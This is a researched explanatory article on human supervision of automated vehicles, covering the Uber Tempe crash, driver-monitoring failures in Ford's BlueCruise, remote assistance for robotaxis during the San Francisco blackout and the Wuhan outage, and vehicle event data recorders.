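At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe. She was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane stretch of road, away from any crosswalk. One operator sat in the driver's seat. Uber required the operator to watch the road with her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and to intervene in an emergency.

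The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software registered as the car approached the pedestrian at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
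| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
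| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Operator turns the wheel |

The radar had enough range to detect the pedestrian when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's designers had also made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely.

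Uber had deliberately added the delay in braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When the software judged that avoiding a collision would require hard braking, it suppressed the braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator received no alert when the delay began, although she was the main safeguard during it.

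After the second had passed, the car would brake if it could still prevent the collision within set braking limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact. In this crash, the alert sounded when the car was less than four metres from the woman, and the car hit her at 39 mph. Full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to below 20 mph if the brakes had responded instantly.

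An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late for the operator, who had needed three seconds to respond earlier in the trip. The Volvo's factory-fitted safety system might have done better, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the automation was running. The two companies regarded the systems as incompatible because their radars shared frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Without any action by the driver, the car would have avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These are a manufacturer's results and assume perfect sensors, but they suggest that automatic braking could work even when too little time is left for a human to take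 over.

The operator had much more time to react than the alert gave her. In police tests at the same hour, an officer driving the car towards the crash site could see a similarly dressed pedestrian from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. However, her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. One of those glances, on the road where the crash took place, lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in the final three minutes, the last time from six seconds before impact until about one second before.

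Until the previous autumn, a second person would have sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, recording unusual events while the driver watched the road. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. The company told investigators that a new tablet had made recording easier and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. A colleague sitting beside the driver would very likely have noticed a television show playing, even though supervising the driver was not the second person's main job and that person too would have spent time looking at a screen.

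A camera also faced the operator throughout every trip, and supervisors could review the video. Uber said they did this infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation, and it kept no record of how often. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found through these reviews that 18 operators had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. In the last quarter of 2017, she had received a reward for her overall performance.

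The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, even though Uber had made her the main safeguard against a known weakness in its software and seldom checked whether she was doing the job. The NTSB named Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

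### Checking that the driver is watching

Car makers now automate the checks that Uber's supervisors rarely made. In the older method, software infers that the driver's hands are on the steering wheel from small turning forces on it. A driver can pass this test while reading a phone, or fool it by hanging a weight on the wheel. Newer systems use a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looks away for too long, warnings escalate from a message to sounds and vibration, and some cars eventually slow down. Manufacturers can also add a lockout, which prevents a driver who has ignored repeated warnings from turning the automation back on during that trip.

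Ford's BlueCruise system combines several of these measures. On approved motorways, drivers may take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road. If a driver looks away for five seconds, the car displays a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and vibration and eventually brakes.

Two BlueCruise crashes in early 2024 show how a driver can avoid triggering these warnings without paying attention. On 24 February, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph in San Antonio hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had received eyes-off-road alerts 29 seconds and eight seconds before impact. During the last five seconds, he looked at the navigation screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, alternating with glances at the road of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. A forward glance of 0.2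 seconds was enough to reset the five-second timer, so the software recorded him as attentive. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

On 3 March, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia at about 72 mph, in roadworks with a 45 mph limit. Two people died. The camera system registered the driver as looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds, but its one saved picture showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had a test driver in another Mach-E look at a phone in that position, the system consistently classified his gaze as on the road. Better monitoring might not have been enough, because the driver was also impaired by alcohol, and BlueCruise's camera was not designed to detect impairment.

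In both cases the driver was the only effective safeguard. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control was designed to ignore vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving, because it could mistake a bridge or road sign for a stopped car and brake without cause. Ford's owner's manual did not specifically mention this cut-off. The separate emergency braking system did not activate either, and Ford told investigators that it would not expect current radar and cameras to recognise a stationary vehicle reliably in such conditions. Uber's one-second pause also limited automatic braking to reduce false alarms. Both companies relied on a person to respond when the system did not.

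A Ford spokesperson told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise." That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which concerns Ford's design of the system. Shepardson, who covered the hearing for Reuters, reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy did not think Ford's updated version would have prevented the crashes.

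Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, already has stricter rules. It expects a warning after three seconds of looking away, and also after a total of ten seconds within any 30. Only a forward look of at least two seconds resets the count. Under these rules, the San Antonio driver would probably have received another warning, unless he had looked ahead for two full seconds at some point. But he had already received two warnings in half a minute and gone back to the screen each time. A lockout is meant to stop this kind of behaviour.

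The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tests whether monitoring systems detect a turned head, a phone-shaped object in the hand and attempts to trick the steering-wheel sensor. In its first round of ratings, in March 2024, it graded 11 of 14 partial automation systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable. These grades compare designs with a checklist, so they don't show how many crashes a better grade would prevent. Crash investigations can't show this either, because they don't include drivers who avoided a crash after a chime made them pay attention again.

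### Switching off and stopping

A supervisor who notices a problem needs a quick way to intervene. Uber's operators could disengage the automation at once by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing a red knob on the console. The operator then had to drive the moving car, because none of these actions made it stop safely by itself. An off switch of this kind is useful only to someone who is ready to take over. A stop control also needs to bring the machine to a safe state.

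For an automated vehicle, that state is the minimal risk condition, a stable stop it is meant to reach when it cannot continue. Arizona adopted a similar definition less than three weeks before the Tempe crash. Developers testing cars with nobody inside had to declare in writing that their vehicles could reach such a condition, but Arizona had no process for checking the declarations. Developers who kept an operator in the car did not have to make a declaration, so the rule treated the operator as a substitute for the car's ability to stop itself.

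A delivery robot can usually stop on a pavement without endangering anyone, though it may get in the way. An aircraft cannot stop in flight. Whether a car can stop safely on a motorway depends on where it stops. If a BlueCruise driver ignores every warning, the car slows to 10 km/h when it can detect the lane markings and stops completely when it cannot. In either case, it may still be in a lane with traffic approaching at full speed.

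Everyone who died in the two BlueCruise crashes had been in, or just beside, a vehicle that had stopped in a traffic lane. Uber's records suggest that its automated test cars faced a less severe form of this danger. Of 37 incidents involving those cars before the Tempe crash, 25 were collisions in which another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The records don't show how many of those drivers were surprised by sudden braking, but the collisions are a reason to consider the traffic behind a car as well as in front of it.

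Pulling onto the hard shoulder would be safer, but the software must be able to change lanes and the road must have a usable shoulder. The San Antonio road had a ten-foot shoulder on the right. In the Philadelphia roadworks, the left shoulder was 4.5 feet wide, too narrow for a car. A vehicle that cannot reach a safe place may do better to continue slowly with its hazard lights on until it can, provided the fault has not affected its steering, brakes or sensors. Remote staff may then be able to help, but the vehicle must manage the first few seconds without them.

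### Better supervisors or none

In 2026 the NTSB asked the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to require all new cars with partial automation to warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, and to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is running. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, so the technology is mature enough for regulation. The Uber crash in Tempe also supports better driver monitoring. The operator had several seconds to see the woman, and the camera Uber installed afterwards, which chimes when the driver looks away and notifies a supervisor, would have warned the operator many times before the crash.

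The case against asking people to supervise rests more on drivers who crash while watching the road as instructed than on drivers who watch television. In the experiment by Victor and colleagues, the 21 drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle, so even a perfect eye-tracking camera would not have warned them. The researchers concluded that designers should either stop relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the car needs an active driver who leads. In its account of the research, the NTSB describes people as poorly suited to monitoring automation, which is hard to reconcile with recommendations that would keep them doing it.

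A driver's readiness to take over depends largely on whether they can be kept active rather than merely watchful. One approach is to have the car assist with steering but not do all of it, so that the driver never stops driving. Another is to have the person drive and the computer intervene only when it detects danger or distraction. Volvo's emergency braking worked this way, and its simulated results in Tempe were better than anything the alert could have achieved. Either approach gives up much of the convenience of hands-free driving, and it is unclear how many buyers would accept that.

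A company testing an unreliable system has less choice, because removing the supervisor would mean relying on software it knows is unfinished, but it can make the supervisor's job easier. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift with a break after two, and removed the one-second pause in braking. It also cut the maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph, which reduced the distance a car travels at top speed during a three-second takeover from 60 metres to 34.

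## Remote staff who assist fleets of vehicles

Companies that remove the supervisor from the driver's seat still employ people to help their driverless taxis and lorries. These remote assistants work in offices, sometimes on another continent, and answer questions that the vehicles send them. Uber's operator in Tempe was supposed to watch the road for the whole trip, whereas a remote assistant usually looks at a vehicle only after it has requested help. The arrangement therefore depends on the software detecting that it has a problem.

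Seven American companies described this work in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator, in February and March 2026. One letter, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), likens the assistants to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, rejected a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Each of its assistants answers one question, usually in seconds, and then returns to a common pool to wait for another vehicle's request.

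### From question to answer

Suppose a robotaxi arrives at a hotel where cones have closed the usual pick-up lane. In its letter, Motional describes how its system handles this kind of scene. The software detects the unusual layout, brings the car to a safe stop, and sends the support centre a description of the situation and a plan for getting through it. An agent checks the car's outside cameras and can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to reach the outer lane. The software compares the agent's suggestion with current sensor data and does not carry it out if something is in the way. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

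Waymo's remote agents may answer questions as minor as whether a car is clean or empty. A program passes each request to an available agent qualified for that type of task. Collisions and other serious events go to a US-based team that also talks to the police and arranges towing. Waymo's letter points to a video in which a car delayed taking an agent's suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make room, then rejoined the lane at the agent's suggestion.

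After Waymo's software requests help from remote staff, it keeps trying to resolve the problem itself, and the company says it succeeds before anyone answers in the vast majority of cases. A count of requests would therefore overstate how often staff change what a car does.

### Remote driving

With remote assistance, the vehicle's own software still has to brake for a child who runs into the road, so a late answer from the assistant should delay the vehicle, not cause a collision. A remote driver, who controls the steering and speed directly, sees the child in a delayed picture, and the command to brake takes more time to reach the car. During a 300-millisecond delay, a car travels almost nine metres at about 65 mph and 1.3 metres at 10 mph.

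Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff do not drive the vehicles. The seventh, Tesla, lets its staff take direct control as a last resort, once the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and the software then limits the speed to 10 mph. Tesla says this allows staff to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a field worker.

The line between remote assistance and remote driving is not always clear. If a Waymo car has stopped in the lane next to the hard shoulder of a fast road, an agent can use a tool to prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo does not regard this as remote driving, and it wrote in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training. Some politicians ignore the distinction. For example, a letter from the office of Rep. Buddy Carter (2026) calls Waymo's assistants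 in the Philippines "remote vehicle operators".

At least two Tesla robotaxis have crashed in Austin while a remote operator was driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, which relies on TechCrunch's reading of federal crash reports. In July 2025 a remote operator took over after the safety monitor in the car requested help, then sped up and drove up a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote operator hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Neither car had passengers.

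The second crash happened below the speed limit for remote driving that Tesla later described to Markey. Such a limit makes mistakes less violent but doesn't prevent them. Two crashes are too few to estimate a rate, especially as Tesla has not published how often its staff drive remotely. Last-resort manoeuvres also tend to begin in awkward places. Even so, both cars hit stationary objects while a second person was on board.

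### What the companies disclosed

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published the letters and followed up with more questions. The table combines the companies' statements from the letters and from the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and assistant.

| Company | Where assistants work | One-way delay | Driving licence |
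|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not given | US |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100 to 140 ms; worst case 500 ms | US |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | US, with a few exceptions for disability |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | US |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given | US, for at least three years |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Median 150 ms from US sites, 250 ms from abroad | US, or Philippine for staff there |
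| Zoox | Several US centres | Worst case 333 ms | US |

Markey takes the range of delays as evidence that each company is setting its own safety threshold. He also thinks Waymo's slower overseas link undermines its claim that physical distance matters less than the route through the network. Waymo had based that claim on its US sites, which are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. The overseas link is slower by only a tenth of a second, while an agent needs seconds to read and answer a question. The wait for a free agent can matter far more than the signal delay in remote assistance. Signal delay is essential information for remote driving, but Tesla gave no figure for it.

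The senator objected to foreign licences because they don't test knowledge of American road rules. Waymo replied that it trains its overseas staff in those rules and keeps the most complex tasks in the United States. Working hours also vary between companies. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, day or night, while May Mobility's shifts last under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

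All seven companies refused to say how often staff intervene. Waymo called the figures trade secrets. May Mobility argued that companies measure assistance differently, so publishing the numbers could mislead people. Motional disclosed that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual static obstacles had fallen from about 90 per cent in 2022 to about 6 per cent, but without the total number of interactions, these percentages don't show whether remote interactions became less frequent overall.

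Markey concludes that the refusals raise serious questions about how autonomous the vehicles are. The website Human Progress argues instead that Waymo's cars must handle nearly everything themselves, because the company has too few agents to cover the fleet otherwise.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which together drive over four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 705,600 minutes of work a week, or at most about 11 seconds per mile and less than two minutes per ride. That is far too little time for them to be driving the cars remotely. It would be enough for a one-minute request for help on every ride, however, so the totals don't show whether requests are rare.

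### How many vehicles one person can assist

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots one operator can handle. They estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to spend on it each time:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

After helping one robot, the operator can help others until the first one needs attention again. The division gives the number of other robots, and adding one counts the first.

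Waymo has about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty. It keeps its request rate secret, so any calculation has to assume one. If each vehicle needed one minute of help in every two hours, the neglect time would be 119 minutes and the fan-out would be 120, so a fleet of 3,000 would keep 25 agents busy. Multiplying the number of vehicles by the requests per hour and the handling time gives the same load (3,000 × 0.5 × 1/60 = 25). With 70 agents on duty, 45 would be free at a typical moment.

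Now suppose that each vehicle needs help twice an hour. The fleet sends 100 requests a minute and the agents can answer 70, so at first the queue grows by 30 vehicles a minute. It eventually levels off because a waiting vehicle doesn't send new requests. With 70 answers a minute for 3,000 vehicles, each vehicle gets an answer about every 43 minutes. It spends 29 of those minutes driving, one being helped and 13 waiting, so about 900 vehicles are waiting at any time.

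The shortage begins at 1.4 requests per vehicle per hour, so the company would have a comfortable margin on an ordinary day but could lose it quickly on a bad one. The example is crude, because some of the fleet is always parked, which reduces the load, while some of the 70 agents handle collisions instead of routine questions, and unusual scenes take longer than a minute. Its most doubtful assumption is that cars run into trouble independently. If they did, random peaks in a large fleet would be small compared with the average, but a single event that confuses hundreds of cars produces a much larger peak.

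### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these confirmations out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

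Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. that day. From about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation far exceeded their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions for them. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began parking the cars or calling them back.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. Over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo cautioned that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that it cannot always tell whether a car needed help. The company also counted more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that its cars crossed successfully that day. The San Francisco County Transportation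 Authority later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire unit on its way to a working fire. Seven incidents involved public transport, including one in which a transit vehicle was held up for 41 minutes. The agency acknowledged that it could not fully separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout, and said its staff had been too busy to record every case.

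Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for clearing stuck cars 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and blamed the slow answers on the same surge in assistance requests that had overloaded the system for freeing the cars.

Waymo told the regulator that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. But the first fire crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it. This was a warning more than two and a half hours before the surge, though one car doesn't prove a problem across the fleet. Waymo also suspended the service too late to clear the streets quickly. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after new rides had stopped.

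Before Waymo published its own account, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected every suggestion they received, or that the company might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's explanation fits a queue that grew faster than staff could answer it. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Agents who answer requests in order of arrival can then waste time on a car that has no room to move, so they may need to free the cars blocking it first.

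Smith also asked what a car does while it waits for an answer. A queue of questions is harmless if cars keep moving safely or pull over, but cars that pause in a traffic lane obstruct the street for every extra minute they wait. Smith wrote that a car that pauses like this, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4, the higher level that companies claim for driverless operation.

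Waymo's remedy mainly reduces the number of requests from its cars. Its staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more context and leads to fewer confirmation requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert. Both changes should help in another blackout, but they may not help if an earthquake or flood causes a different problem for the cars. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to vehicles or say when it would add capacity. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are and offers fewer robotaxis when necessary. That approach could work whatever the cause, as long as the company acts before too many cars are stuck.

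### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an automated vehicle passed a school bus that was loading students after a remote agent incorrectly answered a query from the vehicle. More staff would not have prevented this, because an agent did respond. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

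At about 7:55 a.m. a school bus stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car approaching from the other direction stopped first, as Texas law requires. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by before the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed, but nobody crashed. Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles a month earlier to update their software after similar incidents.

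In his report, Markey cites the case as evidence against the companies' claim that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. He also asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection caused the incident. The NTSB has not determined the cause, but a foreign licence or an overseas connection is an unlikely explanation because the assistant was in Michigan.

The companies' claim is more plausible for some kinds of advice than others. If an assistant suggests a path through a parked lorry, the car's sensors can detect the lorry and the software can reject the suggestion. In Austin, the software requested a person's help because it could not confidently identify what the sensors had detected, so it had little independent basis for rejecting the reply. The danger was breaking a traffic rule, which a check for obstacles would miss.

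The car had behaved correctly until a human became involved. As a safeguard, Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus, because a mistaken "No" could kill a child, while a mistaken "Yes" keeps the car waiting for another minute or so. That would double the staff time for these questions, but would not help much if both people saw the same poor image. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time. Tracking handling time could encourage haste, although nothing in the NTSB's account shows that it did so here.

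### When the connection fails

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. The city had more than 1,000 of these robotaxis, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. Police said nobody was hurt, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some passengers spent nearly two hours in the cars.

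The police cited only a "system failure". ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary written 100 days later, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and that their software then carried out its minimal-risk strategy, which was to stop on the spot. It also reports several rear-end collisions and says that the emergency buttons and the phones on the rear screens failed to bring help. If the commentary is right, the number of assistants on duty made no difference, because neither the cars nor their passengers could reach anyone who could help.

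American companies told Markey that their vehicles can reach a safe state without a connection. Waymo said its cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over, and Aurora said that if a lorry's request goes unanswered, it would, for example, pull safely off the freeway. These are design claims, and the letters contain no test results for a large fleet losing its connection all at once.

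### New rules

China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months in response to the Wuhan outage. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported in July that China had lifted the suspension. *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (Huang, 2026) reported that a mandatory national safety standard was going through approval that month. According to ifeng, the draft requires a vehicle's own onboard system to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance. This requirement addresses the fault in Wuhan more directly than a minimum number of staff would. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, but have since relaxed the rule. At one operator per three vehicles, Waymo's fleet would need 1,000 people on duty.

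In the United States, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has asked NHTSA to investigate and announced a bill covering where assistants are located, their qualifications, signal delays and company reporting. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about driverless vehicles that interfere with emergency services. Texas will require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

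California's governor signed a broader law, Senate Bill 1246, on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) lists its main provisions, which cover where remote drivers work and how they are licensed, technicians who can attend incidents in person, and penalties for blocking emergency operations. Companies will also have to notify local governments of system-wide failures. During the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers still on hold could have learned from such a notice what was happening. San Francisco had asked regulators for more, including emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them.

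## Event recorders in aircraft, cars and robots

The Wuhan police attributed the robotaxi stoppage to a "system failure", an explanation too vague to help engineers prevent another one. A more useful explanation would have to come from data that the cars saved. An event recorder is a protected device or memory that preserves data from before and during an accident. It runs unattended, but its designers have to choose what it will save years before they know what the accident will be.

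### How a recorder works

The event recorder in an ordinary American car usually shares a module with the airbag controls. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), which revised the federal rule for these devices (49 CFR Part 563), explains the design.

Engineers first choose which signals to record. Part 563 requires 15 kinds of data, including the car's speed, the position of the accelerator and whether the brake is on. The recorder then samples each signal at a fixed rate. For the seconds before a crash, that rate has been twice a second since the rule began. If a driver taps the brake for 0.3 seconds, the tap has a 40 per cent chance of falling between two samples and not being recorded, whereas a recorder taking ten samples a second would always detect it.

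Every sample also needs a timestamp, preferably from one clock that all the signals share. Car makers don't fully achieve this, and Part 563 allows a sample labelled one second before impact to date from any moment between 1.1 seconds before impact and the impact itself. At 65 mph a car covers 32 metres in 1.1 seconds, so an investigator may not be able to tell whether a driver braked before or after swerving.

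The samples go into a temporary memory, called a circular buffer, that has room for one record. Once it is full, each new sample replaces the oldest. On an ordinary day the buffer holds only the last few seconds of driving, and nobody reads it.

Under Part 563, a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or the firing of an airbag, triggers a car's event recorder. The recorder then copies its buffer into permanent memory, along with measurements from the crash itself. Capacitors hold enough energy to finish the copying if the impact cuts off the car's battery. If an airbag fired, the recorder must lock the record so that no later event can overwrite it.

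The record has to survive standard frontal and side crash tests. Investigators retrieve it with a tool that the manufacturer must make commercially available, and downloading leaves the original data in place.

A flight recorder runs throughout the flight without such a trigger, overwriting data from many hours earlier, and stops when it loses power. Its case must withstand 3,400 times the force of gravity and temperatures above 1,000°C. The case is bright orange, despite the nickname "black box", and carries a beacon that pings for up to 30 days underwater.

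### Why a recorder cannot keep everything

A recorder that samples *n* signals *r* times a second, at *b* bytes a sample, needs *n* × *r* × *b* × *T* bytes of memory to store *T* seconds of data. Recording a thousand signals four times a second, at four bytes a sample, for 25 hours (90,000 seconds) takes 1.44 gigabytes, a small fraction of what a cheap memory card can hold.

Video needs far more storage. One camera recording at 40 megabits a second produces 450 gigabytes in 25 hours. A car with eight such cameras would need 3.6 terabytes, not counting lidar data.

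To limit storage, designers can keep only the video from around an event. Twenty seconds from one camera takes 100 megabytes, but the recording is useful only if the trigger captures the right 20 seconds. Designers can also save the software's conclusions instead of the pictures. A list of 50 nearby objects, at 40 bytes each and updated ten times a second, takes 1.8 gigabytes over 25 hours. But if the list contains "unknown object" where a woman was pushing a bicycle, an engineer without the picture cannot tell whether the camera was dirty or the software misread a clear image.

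Memory that can survive a crash is also harder to provide than ordinary memory. Ford told NHTSA that the engine computer in one of its 2007 cars could store more than 20 seconds of pre-crash data. The computer had no reserve power and did not meet Part 563's survival requirements. Ford replaced this function with a compliant recorder that kept five seconds.

### What four kinds of recorder keep

The main designs differ in what their makers expected investigators to ask.

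| Recorder | Main contents | Period kept | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flight recorders | Flight measurements, control positions, autopilot settings; cockpit sound | About 25 hours of data; 2 or 25 hours of sound | Pictures, and reasons nobody spoke aloud |
| Car event data recorder, US Part 563 | Speed, accelerator, brake, seat belt and airbag data | 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20 | Driver-assistance status, objects detected, sound and video |
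| Automated-driving storage, UN Regulation 157 | Time and reason for each change of control, emergency manoeuvre or severe failure | Depends on national law | Continuous motion, sensor data and planned path |
| Ethical black box, draft 0.1 | Sensor readings, movements and decisions of a robot | Until the memory is full | Anything the designer leaves out, as most fields are optional |

Aircraft have the most complete records. According to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), American rules require at least 88 measurements, and modern aircraft record more than 1,000. A separate recorder captures cockpit sound. The long-standing American minimum is two hours of sound, but Europe raised its minimum to 25 hours for new large airliners in 2021, and Congress ordered a similar change in 2024.

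When two pilots discuss what they are doing, the voice recorder captures some of their reasons. Norman wanted automation to give the crew a similar commentary. This would have helped investigators too, since when an autopilot silently corrects for a failing engine, the only record of what it did is how the controls moved.

Car recorders store much less data than aircraft recorders. NHTSA paid Virginia Tech to find out whether five seconds of data from before a crash was enough. In the first phase, the researchers studied real crashes and found that five-second records missed the start of the driver's steering in 80 per cent of rear-end crashes, 64 per cent of intersection crashes and 88 per cent of crashes in which the car left the road.

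The second phase used cars that researchers had fitted with instruments, either ordinary drivers' own cars or ones lent to them. To cover 90% of cases, a recorder needed 12.3 seconds of data for rear-end crashes, up to 18.6 seconds for intersections and six seconds for drifting out of the lane. NHTSA therefore chose 20 seconds of data, at ten samples a second, for seven signals.

SAE International, an engineering body, objected that the study measured how long drivers had been acting, not how much data an investigator needs to find the cause of a crash. It added that some older recorders registered steering only in steps of 16 degrees, so the study could have missed small corrections. General Motors thought eight seconds of data was plenty. NHTSA replied that Congress had asked about the causes of crashes, and that driver error contributes to most of them.

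The case for recording 20 seconds depends heavily on intersection crashes, because 12.3 seconds would cover the other two types. Partly automated cars may need more than 20 seconds. In the San Antonio crash, the Ford warned its driver 29 seconds and eight seconds before impact. A 20-second recording would miss the first warning, and Part 563 does not require manufacturers to record such warnings.

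### Recording the reasons for a decision

The NTSB could list each change in the Uber car's classification of the woman in Tempe because Uber's experimental system kept its own detailed logs. A Part 563 record would have shown that the car was travelling at about 44 mph and didn't brake until it was too late. It would not have included the changes in classification or the deliberate pause in braking, so investigators could not have used it alone to explain why the car failed to stop.

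Several commenters asked NHTSA to add data on driver assistance and automated driving. The regulator agreed that such data might help but said the request was outside the scope of its revision.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, requires the cars it covers to have a data storage system for automated driving. It logs each time the driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or suffers a severe failure. Each entry has a date, a time and, where appropriate, a reason, such as the driver braking or not responding. After a crash, investigators can use the log to establish whether a person or the software was driving.

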